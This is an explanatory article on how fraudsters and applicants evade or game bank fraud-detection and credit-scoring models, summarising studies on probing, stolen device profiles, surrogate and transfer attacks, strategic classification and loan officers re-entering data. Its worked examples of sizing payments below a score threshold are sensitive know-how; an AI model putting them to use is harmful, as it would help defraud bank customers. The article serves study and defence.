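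An employee could supply that list in a single conversation, along with a blocking rule or the threshold. This would help a fraudster more than hundreds of test payments would, at least until the bank changed its rules or retrained the model. But Carminati and colleagues assumed what each attacker knew to measure the consequences, so their study can't show how often criminals obtain such knowledge.

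Any system that recognises devices has to run partly on the customer's device. A bank's website or app contains code that collects details such as the browser version, language and time zone, and sends them to the bank or a supplier. A skilled user can examine this code to learn what it collects, but not what the bank does with the data, because the model runs on the bank's servers. Some of the details may carry no weight, and the code doesn't include signals that the bank computes from its own records.

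AI tools may make such inspection easier. *You can't out-build a fraudster with AI*, by the fraud-prevention company Incognia, describes a Reddit post whose author used AI to work out which signals a leading fraud-prevention product was collecting in the browser. Incognia also reports more tampering with apps since AI coding tools became popular, though it says it could not at first be certain that AI was the cause. The Reddit post is one example, and Incognia uses it to argue that banks should buy protection instead of building their own.

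### The trade in stolen device profiles

A criminal can also imitate a familiar device without knowing how much the device matters. He buys a *device profile*, which is a bundle of passwords, login cookies and browser details that malware has taken from a victim's computer. With it, his own computer can pass for the victim's. In the invented score, this roughly doubles the amount he can send to a new payee.

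In the peer-reviewed study *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) examined an invitation-only market that offered profiles of more than 260,000 people. They found that the profiles were designed to get past systems that ask for extra proof of identity when a login looks unusual. In April 2023, police forces from 17 countries shut down a large marketplace of this kind. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 1.5 million listings there, covering more than 2 million identities, and reported 119 arrests. Prices ranged from less than a dollar to several hundred dollars, depending on what a profile contained.

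These figures count profiles for sale, not successful frauds. A profile may lose its value when the victim changes her password or replaces her computer, and it doesn't hide a new payee or an unusual amount. Still, buyers would be unlikely to pay hundreds of dollars for a profile if device recognition didn't affect whether they got into the account.

### What makes learning difficult

A card fraudster's main obstacle is the cost of each answer. At 8 euros per attempt, the 1,800 euros assumed earlier would pay for 225 test payments. That would be more than enough to copy one of Tramèr and colleagues' logistic models from exact scores, but copying one from yes-or-no answers would take 827 on average and cost about 6,600 euros. Fraudsters may recover some of the money through goods bought with test payments that pass.

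Answers can also be misleading. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a bank may approve a payment and block the card later, after an investigator reviews the payment. If the thief has made four payments by then, he can't tell which one led to the block, or whether the cardholder noticed and called the bank. The threshold may also have changed with the analysts' workload.

Some signals stay hidden from a fraudster however many payments he makes. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of the average number of frauds at a payment terminal over the last few days, which neither customers nor fraudsters normally know. Such a signal can change the model's decision even when everything the fraudster controls stays the same.

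The fraudster also has to choose how fast to work. Many payments in quick succession can trigger automatic checks that block the card. If he spreads them out, the bank may retrain its model before he has finished. Lowd and Meek had already asked whether what an attacker learns about a regularly retrained spam filter today would still be useful tomorrow, but they left the question open.

Lunghi and colleagues note that an attacker with unlimited cards could use each one only once, so it would not matter if the card was later blocked, and could finish before the model changed. They ask how many cards a realistic attack would need, but give no estimate. The number depends on the fraudster's goal. Copying an 87-signal model might take thousands of payments, but finding one combination of merchant and amount that usually passes could take far fewer.

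### Claims about probing by AI

Some security companies claim that AI already automates this work. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, Andries Maritz of the authentication company Entersekt describes bots that test a bank's login and payment controls, observe which attempts succeed and which get flagged, and concentrate on the weakest point. He says they keep adjusting signals such as device characteristics and the timing of actions, and that some imitate human typing and mouse movements. He gives no figures and cites no case in which a bot worked out how a bank's fraud model weighed its signals.

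Visa reports that criminals use AI to expand scams and automate parts of their attacks. An executive quoted in Visa's press release says that frauds that once required deep technical skill now take only a prompt. Both statements could equally describe software that automates card testing or writes scam messages, so they don't establish that AI systems are learning how fraud scoring works.

Maritz's account is plausible, because Lowd and Meek's method adjusted an input and observed the response in 2005, without modern AI. An AI agent could save fraudsters much of the time they now spend designing tests and interpreting the results. The agent would still need a working card for each test payment, and the approvals and refusals it received would be just as ambiguous.

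## How well do altered payments and applications pass in laboratory tests?

Suppose a thief wants to send himself four times a customer's usual amount. In the invented payment score, he has little room for manoeuvre. The payee is new because the money has to reach an account he controls, and the device is unfamiliar because it is his own, so he can only change the amount. If r is the payment divided by the customer's usual amount, the bank accepts it when

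−4 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 × (r − 1) < −0.847

The number on the right is the z for the threshold of 0.30. Solving for r gives a limit of about 1.57. The thief can therefore take just under 63 euros from a customer who usually spends 40 euros, which is 61% less than the 160 he wanted.

The fraudster could also buy a stolen device profile to make his computer look familiar. This would raise the limit by 60 euros, so for a single payment the profile is worth buying only if it costs less than that. He can avoid the expense by sending a smaller payment first and another later. Once the bank has accepted 63 euros, the payee is no longer new, and a second payment of 97 euros scores only about 0.16. The two payments bring in 160 euros, as long as the customer doesn't notice the first one in time to stop the second.

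In general, the fraudster is looking for the most profitable input below the threshold:

maximise G(x) − c(x), subject to score(x, h) < threshold

Here x stands for the signals the fraudster can set and h for those he can't, such as the customer's history. G is what he gains if the payment passes, and c is what the changes cost him.

A fraudster rarely knows the score well enough to solve this exactly. Suppose he knows only that the limit is between one and three times the usual amount, with every value equally likely. A payment of r times the usual amount then passes with probability (3 − r) ÷ 2, and his average take is r × (3 − r) ÷ 2 times the usual amount. This is highest at r = 1.5, where three payments in four pass and he takes 1.125 times the usual amount on average. A payment of the usual amount would always pass but bring in less. The most profitable attack here is therefore not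 the one that passes most often, but most laboratory tests report only how often attacks pass.

### Real bank transfers, invented frauds

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested such attacks on just over a million real online banking transactions from one banking group. The records contained no frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones, designed with bank staff to resemble common thefts through phishing and malware.

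The attacker can log in as the victim and read a month of past transactions. He submits only payments that his surrogate model classes as genuine. The receiving account is always new to the victim, because it belongs to the attacker or a money mule.

Attacks on image classifiers usually change the model's inputs directly, pixel by pixel. In banking, changing the inputs directly might produce a daily average and a weekly total that no real series of payments could produce together. Carminati and colleagues therefore varied the payments themselves and recomputed the aggregated signals each time.

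The simulated attackers had four levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker trained a surrogate model on the bank's data from 2012 and 2013, while the bank's own models used data from 2014 and 2015. A second attacker had the bank's current data but didn't know which signals the bank computed. The grey-box attacker knew the signals but had only the old data, and the white-box attacker had an exact copy of the bank's model. Even the black-box attacker had half a million records from the target bank, which few criminals would have.

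The researchers tested six detectors. Each flagged the 1% of transactions it scored highest, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect. The table gives the black-box results for two of the three plans of attack. An attack here means all the payments from one victim's account, and it counts as flagged if the detector catches at least one.

| Detector | 20 payments of €2,500: payments that passed | Attacks flagged | 5 payments of €15,000: payments that passed | Attacks flagged |
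|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct each other's errors) | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Active learning (retrained on analysts' findings) | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| The bank's own system at the time | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

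In the remaining plan, ten payments of €10,000, the pass rate was 60% against the random forest and 99% against logistic regression.

The near-perfect results against logistic regression owe as much to a weak detector as to the attack. Logistic regression caught only 46% of unaltered synthetic frauds, and the bank's own system caught 12%. The random forest caught 96%, so a pass rate of 60% or more against it is more impressive.

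The random forest would still discourage a fraudster. The first plan called for 20 payments per victim, but he submitted only the 58.5% that passed the surrogate, or about 12. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing the random forest, all 12 would pass only 0.4% of the time (0.63^12). In the experiment, 7% of attacks went unflagged, probably because some customers' habits hid the payments better than others'. The plan with larger payments needed only three or four per victim, and 32% of those attacks went unflagged.

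The first plan also looks worse when measured by money taken than by pass rate. Against the random forest, the black-box attacker took €650,507, which equals 260 payments of €2,500, or 28% of the some 940 submitted, compared with a published pass rate of 63%. Part of the gap may arise because the published rate is an average across victims. It would also arise if the researchers stopped counting money once the detector had flagged the account, though their formula doesn't include this step.

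Partial knowledge of the bank's model helped attackers little. Against the random forest, the attacker with the bank's current data got 57% to 59% of his payments through, slightly fewer than the black-box attacker, and the grey-box attacker got 52% to 65% through. The clearest exception was the active-learning detector. For ten payments of €10,000, it flagged 83% of the black-box attacks but only 49% of those by an attacker who knew its signals.

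The white-box attacker had a pass rate of 100% against every detector, but the set-up almost guaranteed this, because he could check each payment against an exact copy of the model and submit only those that would pass. Against the random forest, he could submit only 31% to 39% of the payments he wanted to make, compared with 97% or more against logistic regression. In the first plan, full knowledge of the model more than doubled the amount he stole against the random forest, to €1.58 million. With five payments of €15,000, he stole slightly less than the black-box attacker (€7.7 million against €8.1 million), but the detector flagged none of his payments.

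The attackers had some advantages that criminals would lack. The surrogate and the detectors were trained on similar synthetic examples of fraud, so their errors were more likely to match. Both datasets came from the same bank, so the results don't show how well a surrogate trained on one bank's customers would work at another. Carminati and colleagues add that banks have more data than the researchers had and retrain their models regularly, so the tests may understate how well real detectors work.

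### Learning from decisions alone

A thief with a newly stolen card often has neither the bank's data nor the card's history. The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* starts without either and learns only from which payments pass. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward.

In each round the program gets a new card. It can read some of the card's fixed signals and set some other signals, but the rest are hidden. It draws the values it sets at random from a bell-shaped distribution, earns a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't, and shifts the distribution towards values that have worked. It also learns which values go together, such as a luxury shop and a large amount.

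The main test simulates customers paying at terminals. The detector combines a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejects extreme values. For comparison, another attacker uses mimicry, which means he imitates payments he has seen, either 1,000 of them or the whole training set, without learning from the results of his own attempts. The table shows the average share of attempts that passed.

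| Signals the attacker can neither see nor set | Random forest: first 300 / 1,000 / 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry | Neural network: first 300 / 1,000 / 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% / 37% / 75% | 86% | 72% / 86% / 89% | 90% |
| Terminal's history | 12% / 28% / 53% | 57% | 64% / 85% / 91% | 60% |
| Customer's history | 32% / 57% / 74% | 66% | 79% / 90% / 92% | 75% |
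| Both histories | 24% / 25% / 28% | 26% | 80% / 93% / 97% | 33% |

These pass rates are averages over all attempts so far, so they understate how well the program did by the end. When it could set every signal, it got 37% of its first 1,000 payments past the random forest and 75% of all 4,000, so about 88% of the last 3,000 must have passed.

But a thief can't set the customer's or the terminal's history, so the bottom row is closest to a thief's position. In that row, the program averaged 28% against the random forest, barely above mimicry, so it had learned almost nothing useful about the model. About 18% of the frauds in the test data passed without any alteration.

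The neural network was much easier to fool. With both histories hidden, 97% of attempts passed, more than when the program could set every signal. Perhaps the network relied heavily on the few signals the program still controlled, and having fewer to set helped the program learn faster. The random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network 81%, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer either.

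The results were similar on a public dataset of real European card payments from September 2013. With half the signals hidden and another quarter visible but fixed, the program averaged 64% against the random forest over 4,000 attempts, and 96% against the neural network. But the dataset's publisher had mathematically mixed most of the original signals to protect cardholders' privacy, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the mixed signals a customer might control and picked them at random.

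The program also had advantages that a fraudster wouldn't have. The detector stayed the same throughout, the program received a correct result immediately after each attempt, and it never ran out of cards. At 8 euros per attempt, 4,000 attempts would cost a fraudster 32,000 euros, although the payments that passed might cover this.

More fundamentally, the program earned the same reward for every payment that passed, whatever the amount. Against the invented payment score, such a program could earn the full reward by sending one euro at a time. A high pass rate in this test therefore doesn't show how much money the attacker would make.

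The researchers also simplified the test in a way that works against the attacker, by balancing their datasets so that fraud was far more common than in real traffic. On the artificial payments, 95% of the random forest's flags were correct and it caught 82% of frauds, so it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At the European rate of one fraud in 6,500 card payments, that would produce about 280 false alarms for every fraud. A bank would have to raise its threshold, which would let more frauds through, both altered and unaltered.

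### Attacks that transfer between models

Many attacks depend on *transfer*, where an input altered to fool one model also fools another. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Foe for Fraud* on the same kind of European card data. They altered fraudulent transactions to get past a logistic regression, then gave the successful ones to a random forest.

They used the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers. It moves every signal by the same amount ε, in whichever direction makes the model's answer worse:

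altered input = input + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient describes how the model's error responds to a small change in each signal, and the sign function keeps only its direction.

At ε = 2.2, the share of frauds that the logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that got past it, 34 also got past the random forest. Fok and colleagues report this as a transfer rate of 94%, which leaves out the attacks that failed against the logistic regression. Of the roughly 90 frauds that the logistic regression had caught before they were altered, about 38% got past both models.

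This kind of attack can produce an impossible payment, as the invented payment score shows. The score's three weights are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8, so lowering every signal by ε reduces z by 3.5ε. The thief's payment of four times the usual amount has a z of 1.1, which needs to fall below −0.847, so ε = 0.56 is enough. That reduces the amount only to 3.44 times the usual, so the thief appears to keep 86% of the money. But it also reduces the other two signals from 1 to 0.44, and the new-payee signal can only be 0 or 1.

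Fok and colleagues' alterations have the same problem. Apart from time and amount, all the signals in the dataset are mathematical mixtures of undisclosed originals. In the altered fraud they print in full, each of the 28 mixtures moves by 2.2, the amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53, and the time shifts by 2.2 seconds. A customer can pay a little less or a little later, but there is no known way to shift all 28 mixtures by exactly 2.2. The amount may change so little because the method adds or subtracts the same number everywhere, and 2.2 is a small change to an amount but a large one to most of the mixtures. This explanation is simpler than Fok and colleagues' own, which is that the attack targets abstract signals instead of transaction details.

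They also found that larger values of ε didn't get any more frauds through, and suggest that extreme changes may stop affecting the decision. That is hard to believe for a logistic regression, because each increase in ε lowers z further, so a large enough ε should get every fraud through. The plateau is more likely due to how the software calculated the gradient than to any resistance in the model.

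Attacks transferred much less well between models when Carminati and colleagues tried image-style methods on their bank data. Two of the three methods got past the neural network used to design them more than 98% of the time, but only 16% of the altered frauds got past a random forest trained on the same data. The test also assumed that an insider could write aggregated signals directly into the bank's system. So neither study shows how often a payment that a customer could really make, altered to get past one model, would also get past another, and their figures of 94% and 16% are too far apart to suggest a typical rate.

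### Loan applications

Applicants can change more of the signals in a lender's model, because many of them are answers on a form. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) used a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applications, 300 of which were too risky to accept. Their model rejected 82 of the risky applications in the test data, and the researchers tried to get all 82 accepted.

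Three published attack methods failed completely at first. They stopped altering an application once its estimated risk fell below 0.5, but this lender's threshold was 0.192, so the altered applications still scored as too risky. After the researchers built the real threshold into the methods, all three succeeded every time.

Many of the resulting applications were absurd, however. With one method, 87% of the altered values were impossible, such as a fraction in a yes-or-no field. When the researchers allowed only valid values and left unchanged four fields that an applicant can't simply rewrite, including age and credit history, the success rate stayed at 100%.

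They also tried to make the changes less obvious to staff. They assumed that a loan officer would check ten of the 20 fields, and gave changes to those fields more weight. For one method, this reduced the number of altered fields among those ten from about seven per application to fewer than three. In one case, changing only the answer about the applicant's current account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender could often verify that answer, but in the experiment the applicant was free to choose it.

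Newer models are no safer by default. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two *tabular foundation models*, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Developers train these models on many artificial tables. A lender can then give the model up to about 10,000 past cases along with a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training.

The credit dataset in this study has 28 signals and nine rules that connect them. An attack that changes one signal must keep the others consistent, just as total debt on a real application must equal the sum of the individual debts. The attacker knows the whole model and first uses its gradient to look for a promising change. If that fails, he runs a slower search that keeps the best candidates and varies them.

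The table shows the share of risky applications that each model caught. For the last column, the attacker altered the applications to get past VIME, a neural network for tabular data, and then submitted the same altered applications to the other models.

| Model | Unaltered | Altered to pass this model | Altered to pass VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| XGBoost | 68% | 10% | 10% |
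| STG, a neural network that selects which signals to use | 66% | 53% | 62% |
| TabPFNv2 | 60% | 9% | 10% |
| TabICL | 60% | 10% | 9% |

TabPFNv2 missed 40% of the risky applications even without an attack, and the direct attack raised that to 91%. STG was the exception, and no other model was a good surrogate for attacking it on this dataset.

Attacking through the right surrogate model could work as well as attacking the target model directly, and it worked much better against the random forest. The random forest still caught 28% of risky applications after the direct attack, but that result alone would overstate its resistance, since an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

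The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. Altering applications to pass STG hardly helped against the other models, which still caught between 52% and 59% of them. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance whether his surrogate would work well, like VIME, or poorly, like STG.

Foundation models may make surrogates easier to build because these models need no training, only a sample of past cases. Djilani and colleagues compared foundation-model surrogates for attacking a target of the same kind. On the credit data, a surrogate given other cases from the same population worked better than one given the exact cases the target used. An attacker with similar loan records might therefore not need the lender's own.

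All of these credit results assume that an altered application is as risky as the original. That is true when the applicant is only gaming the model. But if she really earns more or asks for a smaller loan, the model may be right to accept her, and the experiment would count a correct decision as a successful attack.

### From the laboratory to a live system

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of such attacks, five of them on finance. They checked which practical questions each study had taken into account:

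| Question | Studies that considered it |
|---|---|
| Does the attack fool the model? | 53 |
| Are the altered values possible? | 44 |
| Does the attack work against a model with defences? | 19 |
| Does it transfer to another model? | 15 |
| Would the altered case look plausible to a person? | 11 |
| Does its true class stay the same, so that a fraud is still a fraud? | 6 |

Of the 44 studies that checked whether values were possible, only 28 dealt with relations between signals, 33 kept some signals fixed, and just 13 did both and also ran basic checks on data types and ranges. Programs that generate whole records have particular trouble with relations between signals. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of the generated records violated them.

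Researchers disagree about whether an altered payment or application needs to look plausible. A card payment usually doesn't. *FRAUD-RLA* points out that investigators see only the most suspicious transactions, so a person will rarely review a payment that gets past the automatic checks. Plausibility matters more for loans, where a middling score may send the application to an officer who can ask for payslips.

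Even fewer studies measure success in money. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one credit-scoring study because it measured the bank's losses. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether an attack gets large frauds through or shrinks each fraud until it is hardly worth committing.

After their work on the German loans, Cartella and colleagues also tested a live fraud-detection system. They built a surrogate for it, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to pass the surrogate, and submitted them to the real system. For confidentiality reasons, they don't name the system or say what they changed.

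The live system gave 35 of the 44 altered transactions a lower risk score than the originals, but it automatically accepted only six (13.6%), compared with 100% in the laboratory. The surrogate usually predicted correctly that the score would fall, but the drop was seldom large enough for acceptance. Cartella and colleagues suggest aiming for a lower surrogate score to leave a margin for error. In the invented payment score, that would mean sending an even smaller amount.

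There were only 44 attempts, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Even at 6%, a fraudster would profit under the invented costs used earlier, which put the break-even rate at 1.6%. But Cartella and colleagues assumed the attacker had the system's training data, which an outsider would first have to get.

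## What happens when real people learn the rule?

Attackers in laboratory tests alter an input whenever they can, because they usually lose nothing by doing so. A real applicant has to decide whether an approval is worth the effort, and a lender can try to predict her decision. *Strategic classification* is the study of this problem.

Suppose the model would reject an applicant whose signals are x but accept her if she changed them to x′. The change costs her c(x, x′) in money, time or risk of discovery, and an approval is worth B to her. She makes the change when

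B > c(x, x′)

If several changes would get an applicant accepted, she picks the easiest. The lender chooses its rule first, knowing that applicants will respond this way, and wants the rule to separate sound applicants from risky ones after they have responded.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues named the problem in *Strategic Classification* (2016). Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had already described a similar game between a spam filter and a spammer in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). According to the summary by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the 2016 paper proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, but that an efficient method exists for certain cost functions.

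### A stricter threshold

Suppose a lender looks at one signal, the balance in an applicant's savings account, and approves anyone with at least 500 euros. The numbers here are invented. Of 100 applicants, 60 would repay, of whom 40 have 900 euros and 20 have 600. The other 40 would default, of whom 25 have 400 euros and 15 have 300. As long as nobody games the rule, the lender approves everyone who would repay and rejects everyone who would default.

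Then the applicants learn the rule. The risky ones are willing to borrow from friends for a day to raise their balance, which costs them 40 euros for every 100 they add. A loan is worth 100 euros to them, so they will add at most 250. The sound applicants don't inflate their balances, perhaps because they think it dishonest. The lender earns 100 euros on a repaid loan and loses 500 on a default.

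| Threshold | Sound applicants accepted | Risky applicants accepted | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500, before anyone games | 60 | 0 | €6,000 |
| €500, once applicants know | 60 | 40 | −€14,000 |
| €600 | 60 | 25 | −€6,500 |
| €700 | 40 | 0 | €4,000 |

At 600 euros, gaming no longer pays for the 15 poorest applicants, who would have to spend 120 euros to gain 100. At 700 euros, gaming pays for none of the risky applicants, but the lender also turns away 20 people who would have repaid. The lender's records would then show no gaming, even though gaming is the reason those 20 people have no loan.

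If the 20 sound applicants were willing to game, each could pass by spending 40 euros. The lender's decisions would be perfect again, but these applicants would have spent 800 euros in total without becoming any sounder. The strictest threshold also isn't always the best one. If a default cost the lender less than 80 euros, the lender would earn more by keeping the threshold at 600 and accepting the 25 gamers.

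### A rule that expects gaming

A lender can also move weight from signals that are easy to change to signals that are hard to change. Björkegren and colleagues worked out how to do this when the decision is an amount, such as the size of a loan, that rises or falls steadily with the signals. Take one signal with weight β, and a person whose natural level of it is x₀. They assume that moving to x costs her ½c(x − x₀)², so each further step costs more than the last. She chooses x to make

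βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

as large as possible, which gives x = x₀ + β ÷ c. Twice the weight on a signal produces twice the shift, and a signal that is twice as hard to change shifts half as far.

An ordinary model fits the outcome y to the levels x₀ in the training data. The manipulation-aware rule instead chooses the constant α and the weight β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β × (x₀ + β ÷ c))²

The weight appears twice because a larger one also distorts the signal more.

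Gaming damages the predictions because some people find it easier than others, so the lender can't tell whether a high signal belongs to a sound applicant or a skilful gamer. If c were the same for everyone, gaming would barely affect the predictions, because everybody's signal would rise by the same amount and the lender could lower α to compensate.

Most lenders deal with changing behaviour by retraining, which may not help. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, half the people found gaming ten times as easy as the rest. An ordinary model had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining took nearly all the weight off the most heavily gamed signal, and the error fell to about 1,500. People then stopped gaming that signal, so it looked reliable again. The next retraining restored its weight, and the error returned to about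 4,200. This cycle was still repeating after 1,000 rounds. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

That simulation is an extreme case, and the aware rule had the advantage of information about how gaming ability varied. The retrained model also used only the latest round of data. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), simulated a similar case in which the model kept the data from all previous rounds. Its error fell from about 4,000 to 4.4 after three retrainings, compared with 1.9 for the aware rule. But a lender might have to survive the first, very costly rounds.

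### A scoring app in Nairobi

To find out how real people respond, Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults in the city with smartphones. Participants installed an app that imitated *digital credit*, small loans that lenders grant based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. The app recorded more than 1,000 signals, including calls, texts, battery level and the use of other apps, but not the content of messages.

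Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income. The weekly payments were about the size of a typical digital loan, just under five dollars. A baseline survey supplied the true answers, so participants could change the app's predictions but not the answers used to check them.

In the first stage, the researchers measured how hard each signal was to change. In some weeks they paid participants regardless of behaviour. In others they paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (12 US cents) for every incoming call. They varied the amount at random and sometimes deducted money for the behaviour instead.

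People changed their phone use when they learned the rule. An extra cent per text led to about 24 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but the responses taken together were far too strong to be chance.

From these responses the researchers estimated c for 64 signals, which they list in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Under their formula, ten more actions a week cost a person 50 × c cents:

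| Signal | Estimated cost of ten more a week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | $0.02 |
| Calls made | $0.24 |
| Calls received | $0.56 |
| Calls made that go unanswered | $0.96 |
| Different people who send a text | $3.02 |

The order makes sense because texts are cheap, calls cost more, and getting other people to write takes persuasion. Gaming the rule was also twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th, and self-described technical skill explained only a little of the gap.

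The highest cost estimates are hard to take literally, because they imply that one more hour-long call a week would cost a participant nearly $2,000. More likely, hardly anyone responded to that offer, and the statistical method produced a high estimate because it leans towards high costs when the evidence is weak. The experiment shows that people didn't change such signals for a few dollars, but not what they would do for a large loan.

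Some of the best predictors, such as the phone's average battery level, were easy to manipulate. Dropping every such signal would make a rule harder to game, but it would also throw away information. In the researchers' simulations, the aware rule did better by keeping some of these signals at a lower weight.

### Keeping the rule secret or disclosing it

The second stage tested whole rules. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, say, high earners. Some learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for any number of calls or texts. Separately, the researchers assigned each participant either an ordinary rule or a manipulation-aware one, both limited to three signals.

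For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The aware rule added 0.54 cents per call and deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It replaced the amount for texts received with a deduction of 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, which people found somewhat harder to change.

Participants who knew only the target were poor at guessing what the app rewarded. For the income rule, they made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though neither change was statistically significant. Across all the rules, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 39% of cases when the rule was hidden and 75% when it was disclosed. Few of the individual changes were statistically significant.

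The next table gives the typical error, which is the gap in dollars between what the rule paid someone and what it would have paid with perfect information about them. The table pools all the targets, which included income, intelligence and marital status.

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| On behaviour in unrewarded weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
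| Actual error, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. If a lender switched to the aware rule and disclosed it, its error would be only 9.3% higher than with the ordinary rule kept secret, and 11% higher than with the aware rule kept secret. Given the statistical uncertainty, the 23% could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and the 9.3% anywhere from 1% to 18%.

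Once both rules were public, the aware rule's error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was 5%, which could easily be chance because fewer than 100 participants saw each version. The researchers also had to deploy their rules before they had final cost estimates, and they calculate that the median rule they used achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the final one.

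Björkegren and colleagues expected disclosure to double the ordinary rule's error, but the error rose by less than a quarter. Many people who could have earned more by changing their behaviour evidently didn't, or did so less thoroughly than the model assumed. This happened even though the researchers had used focus groups to find the best ways to change each signal and had discussed such methods with participants when they joined.

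The app's predictions were also weak from the start, with ten of its signals together explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. A credit model that predicts well has more accuracy to lose, and a real loan gives people a stronger reason to game the model.

Few lenders could afford to run such an experiment before launching a model, so the researchers tried a cheaper way to estimate the costs. They asked people, including academics and Busara staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each reward. In the 2020 version of the study, the predicted costs correlated at 0.75 with those measured in the experiment. In the 2025 version, the correlation is only 0.30, which makes a survey a much poorer substitute.

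### Applicants outside the experiment

The Nairobi participants were playing a game whose rules the researchers had set, and winning carried no stigma. There is less evidence from real programmes. A 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for keeping savings in a mobile account. This shows that people know what lenders look at, but it doesn't show that they deceive lenders, because some of those savers may have become better borrowers.

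A clearer case comes from outside lending. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer and qualify for aid. The households could infer from the question what the government might weigh, without knowing the formula or using trial and error.

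### Loan officers who try again

A bank's own staff can game its model too, and they have better access to it than any applicant. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only recorded facts such as income, debts and account history. It automatically rejected any application rated worse than a set threshold, and loan officers couldn't override the rejection.

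The officers could, however, change the data and ask for a new rating. They had a reason to do so, because their bonus of up to a quarter of their fixed salary depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan over the threshold was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving the rating of an already acceptable loan by one step.

Officers requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application, and requested 69 for a single application. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt for each application. Officers generally didn't know that a separate risk-management system stored every attempt.

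On 4 May 2009, for example, a loan officer entered an application for 4,000 euros from a customer with debts of 23,000 euros and a monthly income of 1,900. It received a rating of 12, one step short of the 11 needed to pass. Eleven minutes later the officer raised the income to 1,950, which changed nothing. He then cut the debts to 10,000 euros, and the rating improved to 11. He withdrew that version and tried debts of 19,000, which failed, so he went back to 10,000 and booked the loan. The last four attempts took less than two minutes.

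Nobody needs such an explanation for every repeated attempt, since officers also correct typing errors. But in January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the threshold from 14 to 11 and left the officers' sales targets unchanged. If the repeated attempts were only corrections, they should have stayed where they were. Instead, they moved with the threshold:

| First rating | Average attempts, threshold at 14 | Average attempts, threshold at 11 |
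|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

Officers tried hardest with applications that had just missed the cutoff. Strategic classification would predict this, because a near miss needs only a small change. The tighter threshold discouraged them from working on applications rated 15 or worse and gave them a new reason to work on those rated 12 to 14.

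Default rates confirm that many of the changes were false. Under the old threshold, 7.1% of loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year if the officer had entered the data once or twice, compared with 12.2% if he had entered it more often. Under the new threshold, the figures for a final rating of 11 were 7.8% and 10.1%. Among loans that comfortably passed, the number of entries made no significant difference to the default rate.

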